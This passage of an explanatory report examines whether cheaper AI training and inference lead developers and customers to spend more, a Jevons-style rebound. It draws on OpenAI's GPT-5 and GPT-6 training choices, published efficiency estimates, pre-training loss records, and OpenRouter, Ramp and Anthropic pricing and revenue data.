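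Suppose a developer has reserved 50,000 chips for 100 days to train its next model, and a new method then halves the compute that the model needs. The developer has several options:

- It can train a larger model, using all the chips for the full 100 days and doubling its effective compute.
- It can train the planned model on all the chips in 50 days and release it seven weeks early. With a 1% saving, the release would come one day early.
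- It can train the planned model on half the chips and give the other 25,000 to researchers for experiments, which may lead to further savings.
- It can use the spare chips to serve users, if it has more demand than it can handle.
- It can cut its prices and use the chips to serve the extra demand. Cheaper training does not in itself make a model cheaper to run, so the developer gives up some profit on each query unless the new model is also smaller.
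- It can take the saving as profit by returning rented chips, renting out its own or ordering fewer next time.

Larger runs and extra experiments both use the saving to improve models, but only larger runs raise estimates of training compute. Finishing early postpones the decision about how to use the chips, because all 50,000 are free again after 50 days.

Serving users already takes a large share of computing at the big developers. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on it in 2024, or 26% of its total compute spending. That excludes whatever Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 are 40% for Anthropic, 21% for MiniMax and 5% for Z.ai. The Anthropic figure comes from press reports of the company's projections, and its spending has since grown so much that the split may have changed.

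These differences affect where a saving is likely to go. A developer with a waiting list of paying customers gives up revenue each time it assigns spare chips to training. Z.ai had much less reason to move chips out of research. It spent about 20 times as much on development compute as on serving users, so even a small saving on development would have been large compared with the compute its customers used.

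### GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Developers do not publish how they used the chips freed by a particular improvement. But in 2025, one saving was large enough for outsiders to see some of its effects.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each full generation of GPT had previously used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues. OpenAI has not published either number, but Epoch AI considers the ranking very likely.

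The saving came from post-training, in which developers teach a model to be useful after pre-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed better ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering. These methods rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the approaches that succeed.

Before these methods, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. The total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninefold reduction.

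Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is rough because it rests on limited data and varies between tests. Later evidence supports the general point that post-training can greatly improve a model without more pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two models predicted text about equally well after pre-training, but GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

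If OpenAI had put the whole saving into its next final run, it would have spent at least as much on GPT-5 as on GPT-4.5. It apparently spent less, so the rebound on the final run was below 100%. The rebound was also above zero, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at useful tasks such as coding and search. The exact figure depends on GPT-5's training cost, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. If GPT-5 cost half as much to train as GPT-4.5, the rebound was 44% and effective compute grew 4.6-fold, based on Epoch AI's illustrative figures.

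OpenAI's total spending on development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The increase alone is about 20 times the $200 million in Epoch AI's example. Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. The smaller run counts against the idea that developers always put savings straight into the next run, but there is no sign that OpenAI kept the savings as profit.

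### Why OpenAI did not train a larger GPT-5

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time. Expanding post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model because the model has to work through practice problems. It also requires a large supply of good problems and data, which take time to design and collect.

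OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as a "big disaster" for being worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

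A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which may have contributed. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

If this account is right, competition pushed OpenAI to finish sooner with a smaller run, whereas in the earlier two-developer example it forced both developers to put their whole saving into training. The elasticity formulas also assume that a developer knows how to turn extra compute into a better model. In early 2025, OpenAI did not yet know how to use GPT-4.5's level of compute with the new methods, so experiments were a better use of spare chips than a larger final run.

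### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Post-training had started at about 1% of pre-training compute, so developers could multiply it several times without noticeably increasing a run's total compute. But by one estimate they could expand it tenfold every four months. At that rate it would match pre-training in eight months, and any large increase after that would require a much larger run. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore forecast that training GPT-6 would take far more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless good training data or practice problems ran short.

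The forecast appears to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, described its training run as the company's largest (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI pre-trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate data center in Texas, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (吕 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*).

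The number of chips does not settle the comparison with GPT-4.5, because OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run lasted. Epoch AI's ranges imply that GPT-4.5 took between 3.6 million and 16.5 million chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the low end in 36 days and the high end in 165, and newer chips would need less time. Clark's statement is better evidence, since it compares Astra with every earlier OpenAI run. He made it at a launch briefing, where the company had an interest in emphasizing scale, but an error on this point would be surprising.

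Some of the additional computing went into safety and alignment rather than making the model more capable. In an interview summarized by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that a large amount of compute had gone into this work, which aims to make the model behave as its developers intend.

OpenAI's own measurements also suggest a shift back toward pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports how well its models predict text after pre-training alone. The test used a sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of the training data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was the larger GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.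 Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's other progress in those years came from post-training.

Pre-training then began to improve quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. This timing matches Epoch AI's account, in which OpenAI focused on post-training until it had reason to scale up the whole run again.

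It is unclear how much of the improvement came from larger runs. Better algorithms or data would also reduce the error, and OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small.

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a rival explanation for the whole episode, arguing that OpenAI tried for two years to scale up pre-training and failed. On this view, OpenAI solved its technical problems in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then ran larger and larger jobs on chips it had not previously been able to use well. gw considers this the default explanation that others should have to beat, but does not claim that it is certain.

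Epoch AI's account and gw's both predict a small run in 2025 and a large one in 2026, so it is hard to tell them apart using the published data. But they have different implications for the next big saving. If OpenAI chose post-training because it offered better returns, developers may again keep their final runs small for a year or more when a promising new method appears. If OpenAI could not get larger runs to work, GPT-5 is weak evidence of what a developer does when free to choose.

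## Has spending on training grown as training became more efficient?

Over the past decade, AI training has become far more efficient, and developers have spent far more on it. The spending growth is fairly well documented, but estimates of the efficiency gains differ widely. It is even harder to tell whether one caused the other.

### Estimates of yearly efficiency gains

To measure how fast training becomes more efficient, researchers record the training compute, release date and test scores of past models. Some pick a level of performance and fit a trend line to the compute that successive models needed to reach it. Others fit a statistical model in which performance depends on both compute and date.

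Anson Ho's essay on software progress for Epoch AI collects the main results. Ho led two of the papers, and the others are by Aaron Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. In the table, a yearly multiplier of 3 means that matching a given model takes a third as much training compute one year later.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly multiplier | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model and trend lines | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
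| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Main approach | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Least-squares regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 (range of estimates) |
| Scher, 2025 | Trend lines | 16 (overall guess: 20) | 2 to 200 (80%, for the guess) |
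| Ho's best guess, 2026 | Judgment, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Trend lines are often fitted to only a handful of AI models, so a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become about 240 million (5^12) times more efficient in a year. Statistical models give steadier estimates but need stronger assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Whitfill argued that without this assumption, progress could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

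Ho still thinks that "several times per year" is probably right, because different methods and individual comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho infers a yearly multiplier of 2 to 5 from comparisons like this.

The higher estimates are harder to believe. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would have risen nearly a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the difference.

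Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two. Over the period, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is below every central estimate in the table, but the experiment left out unpublished methods and focused on pre-training. Its largest runs also used only 10^19 FLOP, and some improvements help large runs more than small ones.

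*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three more estimates of the yearly efficiency gain, all similar. Epoch AI estimates that compute needs halve every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Amodei guesses a factor of 4, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate 3 from open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The calculations below use 3 as a cautious value and 10 as a high one.

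### Growth in budgets

The cost of training frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to research cited in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025). At that rate, the cost of a run grows about 1,100-fold in eight years, which is consistent with the more than 1,000-fold rise in compute spending that Epoch AI reports.

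Because chips also got cheaper, the computing used for training grew faster than its cost. If price performance doubles every two years, a budget that grows 2.4-fold a year buys about 3.4 times as many operations each year. Computing grew even faster in the early years of deep learning. Schön and colleagues cite a 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2018, or about eightfold a year.

If software efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute grew about tenfold a year, and software accounts for a little under half of that growth, measured in doublings. If software efficiency instead grew tenfold each year, effective compute grew 34-fold a year, and software accounts for about two-thirds of the growth.

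Final training runs have not grown steadily. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the best models grew more slowly in 2025 than observers had expected, because developers put their limited compute into post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Total budgets kept rising, and OpenAI's spending on development compute was projected to nearly double that year.

### Would budgets have grown anyway?

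These trends rule out the simplest version of the argument that drove down Nvidia's shares, which is that developers spend less each year as their training becomes more efficient. But efficiency gains could still have kept budgets lower than they would otherwise have been, while other factors raised budgets by more.

The elasticity formula illustrates how little can be concluded from the trends. If efficiency is multiplied by A, spending changes by a factor of A^(e − 1), where e is the price elasticity. The table assumes A = 3 a year, leaves out the effect of cheaper chips, and shows how much other causes must have contributed for spending to grow 2.4-fold.

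| Elasticity | Yearly effect of efficiency on spending | Growth needed from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×0.58 | ×4.2 |
| 1 | ×1.0 | ×2.4 |
| 1.8 | ×2.4 | none |

Every row fits the data equally well. In the top row, efficiency cuts spending by 42% a year but budgets still rise because of other causes, while in the bottom row efficiency explains the entire increase. With an efficiency multiplier of 10, other causes would have to raise budgets 7.6-fold a year in the top row, and an elasticity of about 1.4 would be enough for efficiency to explain all the growth.

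Spending on training could also have grown for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Investors who expected AI to take over human work and companies afraid of falling behind had reason to fund larger runs whether or not algorithms improved.

Higher spending can also make training more efficient. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI. If better data is the main source of efficiency gains, larger budgets paid for some of those gains. Part of the link between spending and efficiency may also come from how researchers count compute. When a large model produces training text for a smaller one, they usually count only the smaller model's training compute, so money spent on the large model appears as an efficiency gain.

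### Cases closer to a test

A convincing test would compare two similar developers, only one of which gets a more efficient training method, for reasons unrelated to its finances. The difference between their next budgets would measure the method's effect on spending. But a published method reaches every developer at once, which leaves no comparison group, and if a company keeps its method secret, outsiders don't know when it started using it. A researcher would also need to know what companies had planned to spend before the discovery.

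The reasoning methods of late 2024 were close to a sudden, large saving in compute, and growth in final training runs slowed afterward. This is evidence against a strong Jevons effect on final runs, at least for a year. It is only weak evidence about total development spending, which was rising for many reasons.

Developers with limited access to chips provide a different kind of evidence. Investor enthusiasm, one of the main alternative explanations, is weaker in their case because it cannot easily increase their physical compute. Their next training runs can show whether they reinvest efficiency savings, but these developers are not a fair test of the Jevons paradox because they cannot buy many more chips after an efficiency gain.

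The AI company Magic, for example, made training more efficient and then spent more to train a better model. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic explains that it had to rely on better algorithms because it lacks the 100,000 chips of a large developer. It first matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open model, with about a fiftieth of the training compute, at a cost of about $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a run with ten times as much compute, still only about a fifth of what DeepSeek had used. The resulting model outperformed every publicly available open base model at predicting text.

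Magic's figures also give an estimate of DeepSeek's training compute. Magic says its smaller run used around half of GPT-3's pre-training compute, which was about 3.1×10^23 FLOP. Fifty times the compute of that smaller run is roughly 8×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek therefore did a much larger run after the efficiency gains that had alarmed Nvidia's investors, even though US export controls restrict which chips it can buy. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large the run would have been without those gains.

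Both developers reinvested their savings, but companies that don't reinvest have less reason to publicize it. Comparing companies can also mislead. Magic pursued efficiency because it was short of chips, and if shortages often have this effect, the most efficient developers will tend to have the smallest budgets, even if efficiency leads each of them to spend more.

### A break in OpenAI's pre-training record

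In November 2026, OpenAI published pre-training measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5. They measure log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct token in a test text. Lower values mean better predictions.

Cotra, Denain and a colleague at the AI evaluation group METR fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, the sevenfold acceleration described earlier. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

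METR's estimates of the size of the break range from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz warns that the chart may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If the newer tokens contain more text, each is harder to predict, and the chart understates progress before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

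Even a perfectly measured break would not separate the effect of efficiency from that of larger runs. Pre-training error depends on effective compute, which is the size of a run multiplied by its efficiency, so tripling the size could reduce the error as much as tripling the efficiency. To tell them apart, outsiders would need the training FLOP that Raschka asked for. They could start with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Because these models scored about equally well, dividing GPT-4.5's pre-training compute by GPT-5.5's would give the efficiency multiplier that OpenAI gained between them.

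The timing does not help separate better methods from larger runs either, since both may have arrived within the same few months. gw notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again between the two models.

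Anthropic's pre-training record, published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), provides a partial check. Techkoll reports METR's finding that Anthropic's error also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's error had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. An efficiency method that spread across the industry would probably have caused similar breaks at both companies, so the difference points to something specific to OpenAI, such as the problems with large runs that gw describes. This evidence is weak because the companies used different test data and may not share their best methods.

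Progress in overall capability did not speed up at the same time. Neither Epoch AI's index of model capability nor METR's has a matching break in its trend. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that improving at this can raise test scores while pre-training error hardly changes. Kaplan points out that pre-training error also leaves out reinforcement learning. The sevenfold acceleration in this measure therefore does not mean that effective compute as a whole accelerated sevenfold.

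### Computing's share of GDP before and after 2000

The history of ordinary computing is a reason not to assume that training efficiency and spending will keep rising together. In the four decades up to 1999, computing got cheaper and took a growing share of US GDP. After 2000, it kept getting cheaper, but its share of GDP fell.

Falling prices alone therefore cannot explain both the rise and the decline. Epoch AI notes that before the dot-com crash, it seemed natural to assume that spending would keep rising as computers improved, and the data supported that assumption. The record for AI training is much shorter, and nearly all of it comes from a period when models were gaining important new abilities, so it offers little evidence about what developers will do if customers stop paying for improvements.

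Computing's share of the economy fell after 2000 even though spending on it still grew modestly, because the rest of the economy grew faster. If AI followed the same pattern, compute spending would not approach the national wage bill, but chip demand would also not collapse as investors feared in January 2025.

### Electricity use

In 2022, David Patterson and colleagues at Google forecast that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink if the whole field adopted the best available practices. That same year, however, researchers at Meta reported that their company's energy demand kept rising despite efficiency gains.

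Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026). Their consumption was nearly flat for much of the 2010s but has grown by about 12% a year since 2017. In the agency's main scenario, it reaches around 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies growth of about 16% a year. Schön and colleagues report that Google's total emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency improvements and larger purchases of renewable energy.

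These totals are a poor test of the Google forecast, which concerned only training. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2022 breakdown from Facebook, in which training took about 20% of the power used for AI, experiments took 10%, and running finished models took 70%. Data centers also do much work unrelated to AI, and published estimates of AI's share vary widely. Emissions are an imperfect measure too, because a company can reduce them by buying cleaner power while its electricity use rises.

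The cost of frontier runs is more direct evidence. That cost more than doubled each year. If energy's small share of it and the price of power stayed roughly constant, the electricity used to train a frontier model grew just as fast, so the largest models had probably not reached the plateau.

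## Do falling prices bring in the revenue that pays for larger runs?

A developer can keep putting efficiency gains into larger training runs only while someone pays for the computing. The money comes from customers and from investors who expect more customers. Efficiency affects both groups through prices. When a model becomes cheaper to run, competition pushes its developer to charge less, and customers buy more. The resulting revenue helps determine the next training budget.

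Cheaper training alone has little effect on prices, which depend more on the cost of answering each query. But faster chips, better code and smaller models of equal quality usually make both training and answering queries cheaper.

### Revenue and the elasticity of demand

Developers charge most business customers by the token, so revenue is the price per token times the number of tokens sold. If the price falls to a fraction k of its old level and customers have a price elasticity of e, then

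change in revenue = k × k^(−e) = k^(1 − e)

The algebra is the same as for the rebound, but e is now the customers' elasticity of demand rather than the developer's. A price cut raises revenue if e is above 1, lowers it if e is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if e is exactly 1.

A developer pays for training out of the revenue left after serving costs, so its training budget can shrink even when revenue holds steady. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of tokens that cost it $5 billion to serve. If it halves its price and the price elasticity of demand is 1, it sells twice as many tokens for the same $10 billion. If its cost per token has also halved, it still has $5 billion left. If it cut the price only to match a rival and its cost per token is unchanged, serving now costs $10 billion and nothing is left for training.

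### Two prices that can move apart

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen steeply. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that a GPT-4-class model became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, cites estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls between 5-fold and 13-fold a year.

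The price customers paid per token on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, stayed roughly constant during 2025 because customers kept moving to better models. Demirer and colleagues observed that developers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model and usually launched its successor at a similar price. Some charged more for the new model. *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5.

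A developer can therefore escape falling prices, for a while, by training a better model. Most of the revenue comes from better models. Dubach cites a survey of large companies in which open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, handled 19% of tokens but accounted for 4% of spending. This gives the leading developers a commercial reason to reinvest, as long as customers keep moving to better, more expensive models.

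### OpenRouter's figures for 2026

Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, OpenRouter customers' paid token use rose 44-fold, their spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price per token fell 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four weeks, customers used 39% more tokens than in the previous four and spent about the same, which implies that the average price fell 28% and the elasticity was about 1.

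The totals for the whole period give a different number:

elasticity = ln 44 ÷ −ln 0.17 ≈ 2.1

This is an average of the elasticities within the period, weighted towards the months when the price fell most. If OpenRouter calculates its quarterly figures the same way, and we leave out the first quarter, only about an eighth to a fifth of the price fall (in logarithms) came in the second quarter, so the 5.5 gets little weight in the average.

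The elasticity of 5.5 is the least informative of the quarterly figures because this method treats all growth in token use as a response to price. It gives 5.5 whenever the price falls by 10% and token use rises by 79%, even if the growth came from new customers, better models or OpenRouter's own growing popularity.

The same problem affects the elasticity estimate of 2.1. If the true elasticity were exactly 1, the price cut alone would have raised token use 5.8-fold and left spending unchanged, and other causes would account for the remaining 7.6-fold growth in both token use and spending. That explanation fits the totals just as well, so the totals don't show whether lower prices added any revenue.

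The average price also depends on which models customers buy. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half within months. When a customer switches from an expensive model to a cheap one, the average price falls even if no seller has changed its prices.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the price elasticity of demand as falling toward zero, but OpenRouter's figures put it close to 1. An 83% price cut would wipe out most of the revenue if elasticity were near zero, but would leave revenue roughly flat if it were near 1.

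OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, and Kedrosky notes that developers and others eager to use the newest models dominate the platform. Its figures exclude subscriptions, purchases made directly from AI companies, free models and customers who bring their own access keys.

### Why one product's elasticity exceeds the market's

A price cut on one model draws customers away from others. Suppose a seller lowers its price by 10% and sells 30% more tokens, with 25 points of that increase coming from rivals and 5 from new use. Its revenue rises by 17%. If every seller makes the same cut, customers have no reason to switch, so each seller sells only 5% more and total revenue falls by 5.5%.

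OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily token use before and during a 19-day OpenAI discount program that began on July 27, 2026. For most of that time, the effective discount was 90% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 60% on GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI did not discount GPT-5.6 Sol, which had launched on the same day as the other two models and serves as a comparison.

| Model | Effective discount | Token use | Spending (approximate) | Implied elasticity |
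|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | ×13.8 | ×1.4 | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | ×5.6 | ×2.2 | 1.9 |
| Sol | none | ×1.1 | ×1.1 | – |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two and don't account for the smaller discount in the first three days. Sol's small rise suggests that most of the jump in Luna and Terra was a response to price, so this comparison is better evidence than the yearly totals.

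This evidence covers only two products, though. Their combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Even if every extra token was new usage, the discounts raised the platform's total by only about 8%.

Some of the tokens came from users who switched from other models. OpenRouter attributes about three-quarters of the gain in share to share taken from other companies' models. But a rival with unchanged sales also loses share when the total grows, and most of the main rivals sold more tokens during the program, with Anthropic the exception. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain came from switching and how much from new use.

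Usage in the six days after the program was 38% higher than during it, even though Luna's price had doubled from its lowest point. About a third of the customers who had tried the two models kept using them. Customers may take weeks to build a model into their products, so a short comparison could understate their eventual response to lower prices. Usage could also have grown for other reasons.

Demirer and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices. Because the model is the same, differences in sales are more likely to come from price. They also adjusted for speed and for lasting differences between hosts. They estimate an elasticity just above 1, which includes customers switching between hosts. The elasticity for the whole market should be lower, so they think price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the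 short run. Their estimate covers only open models and day-to-day changes, so it misses new products that cheaper AI might make worthwhile later.

### Corporate customers and Anthropic's sales

Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks AI spending by thousands of American businesses. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that from January 2025 to November 2026, Ramp customers' token use rose about 85-fold and their AI spending 29-fold. Those figures imply an elasticity of about 4, but this again counts growth that had other causes as a response to price.

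Ramp customers' spending on tokens rose 42% in July 2026 but only 1.5% in August and September combined, according to 资本记事 (2026) in *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估*, a column on the Chinese site Sina Finance. In October, AI spending rose 1.65% to a new peak, according to Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The slowdown may have been brief, since 资本记事 reports that by mid-November spending was up 12% on the previous period and token use was up 27%, which implies an elasticity of about 1.9.

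This is partly because employers began to control costs. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Other companies made a cheaper model the default. Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that frontier models' share of Ramp customers' tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. If this continues, developers will find it harder to make up for falling prices by selling a better model.

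Ramp's totals depend on a few heavy buyers. Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that in July the top 1% of businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, while the median business spent $11.95. The sample behind the token figures also overrepresents technology companies. Card payments exclude contracts that large companies sign directly with a developer and purchases through cloud marketplaces. Tunguz estimates that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these routes.

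Anthropic's own sales look much stronger. Its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 13.6 times as much as a year earlier, according to Tunguz's reading of the filing for its planned share sale. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before, so new customers explain only part of the growth.

Tunguz infers a price elasticity of demand well above 1 from one episode. In November 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which cut the cost of a typical task, and the company's quarterly sales growth then rose from 48% to 132%. But customers may also have bought more because the new model was better. Some of the sales probably came from competitors, so one company can grow this fast even if price cuts reduce the industry's total revenue.

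But in the same filing, Anthropic estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, according to 资本记事 and SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article. If Anthropic calculated this by applying the old prices to the tokens it sold, the figure does not account for the extra sales that lower prices brought in, so it would not show that the cuts lost money overall.

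### Fixed budgets and new uses

Ordinary budgeting can produce an elasticity of exactly 1. Dubach imagines a bank that has set aside $2 million for using AI to review contracts. When the price falls tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts and still spends $2 million. The manager in charge would struggle to justify a bigger budget for a product that has become cheaper.

The argument applies best to work the bank has already decided to do. Cheaper tokens can also make new kinds of software practical, such as agents, which carry out long tasks and may call a model hundreds of times for each one. In a simulation by Zhang and Zhang, whose model of competing developers appeared earlier, demand grows faster than prices fall because developers redesign their products around cheap AI. They call this a "structural Jevons paradox". The simulation shows that the mechanism can work under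 their assumptions, but not that it is working now, since the result doesn't come from customers' purchases.

Evidence on agents is mixed. 资本记事 reports that agents account for more than 95% of the computing used to run models on some Chinese platforms. Ramp (2026) finds that most AI spending by its American customers still goes to work that people direct and supervise. If agents eventually take over employees' work, companies could pay for them out of wage budgets, as Epoch AI argues, and the bank's $2 million would no longer be the limit.

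### From revenue to the next training budget

Slower revenue growth leaves a developer with less of its own money for training and may also drive away investors. Suppose a developer has $10 billion a year left after paying to serve its users, expects this to double, and plans to raise another $10 billion from investors. It can then plan to spend $30 billion on development. If the $10 billion doesn't grow, the plan shrinks to $20 billion. But the investors were counting on that growth, so they may withdraw too, which would cut the budget to $10 billion. A developer that depends on outside capital can therefore lose much of its budget when expectations change, even if its current sales hold steady.

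Higher chip rents can also reduce the money available for larger runs. Between late August and late November 2026, the rent on Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48% while Anthropic's average price fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million tokens, according to 资本记事. Anthropic's profit per token may not have fallen, however. Tunguz argues that smaller models, reuse of earlier answers and other savings have been reducing the cost of a token faster than rents have been rising.

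Long compute contracts delay any effect of revenue on training. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), from December 2026 Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month to SpaceX, which rents out chips in its own data centers. After early 2027 Anthropic can end the contract with 90 days' notice, during which it would owe about another $9 billion. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a contract that runs until June 2029. A company with commitments like these can't cut its compute the month after sales fall short.

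Weak sales could even leave more compute for training at first. When demand falls short, a developer that has already paid for its chips needs fewer of them to serve users and can use the rest for research or the next run. The compute available for training falls later, when contracts expire and the developer orders fewer chips than it had planned.

Outside capital can lengthen the delay further. Large technology companies can pay for AI from their other businesses, and five of them spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, by Dubach's count. Investors in a younger company may accept years of losses if they expect a large market. Companies that rent out chips can tolerate less delay, since many borrow against their hardware. 资本记事 reports that some lenders have cut the share of a purchase they will finance from 80% to 50%. If that persists, developers will have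 fewer new clusters to rent, even if their own investors remain patient.

### Did chip rents fall in November 2026?

In late November, several outlets reported that rents for AI chips were falling. Much of the coverage came from a single client note by the research firm SemiAnalysis. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reported that SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to 35%, and that Anthropic was not renewing its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX was already offering those H200s to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour.

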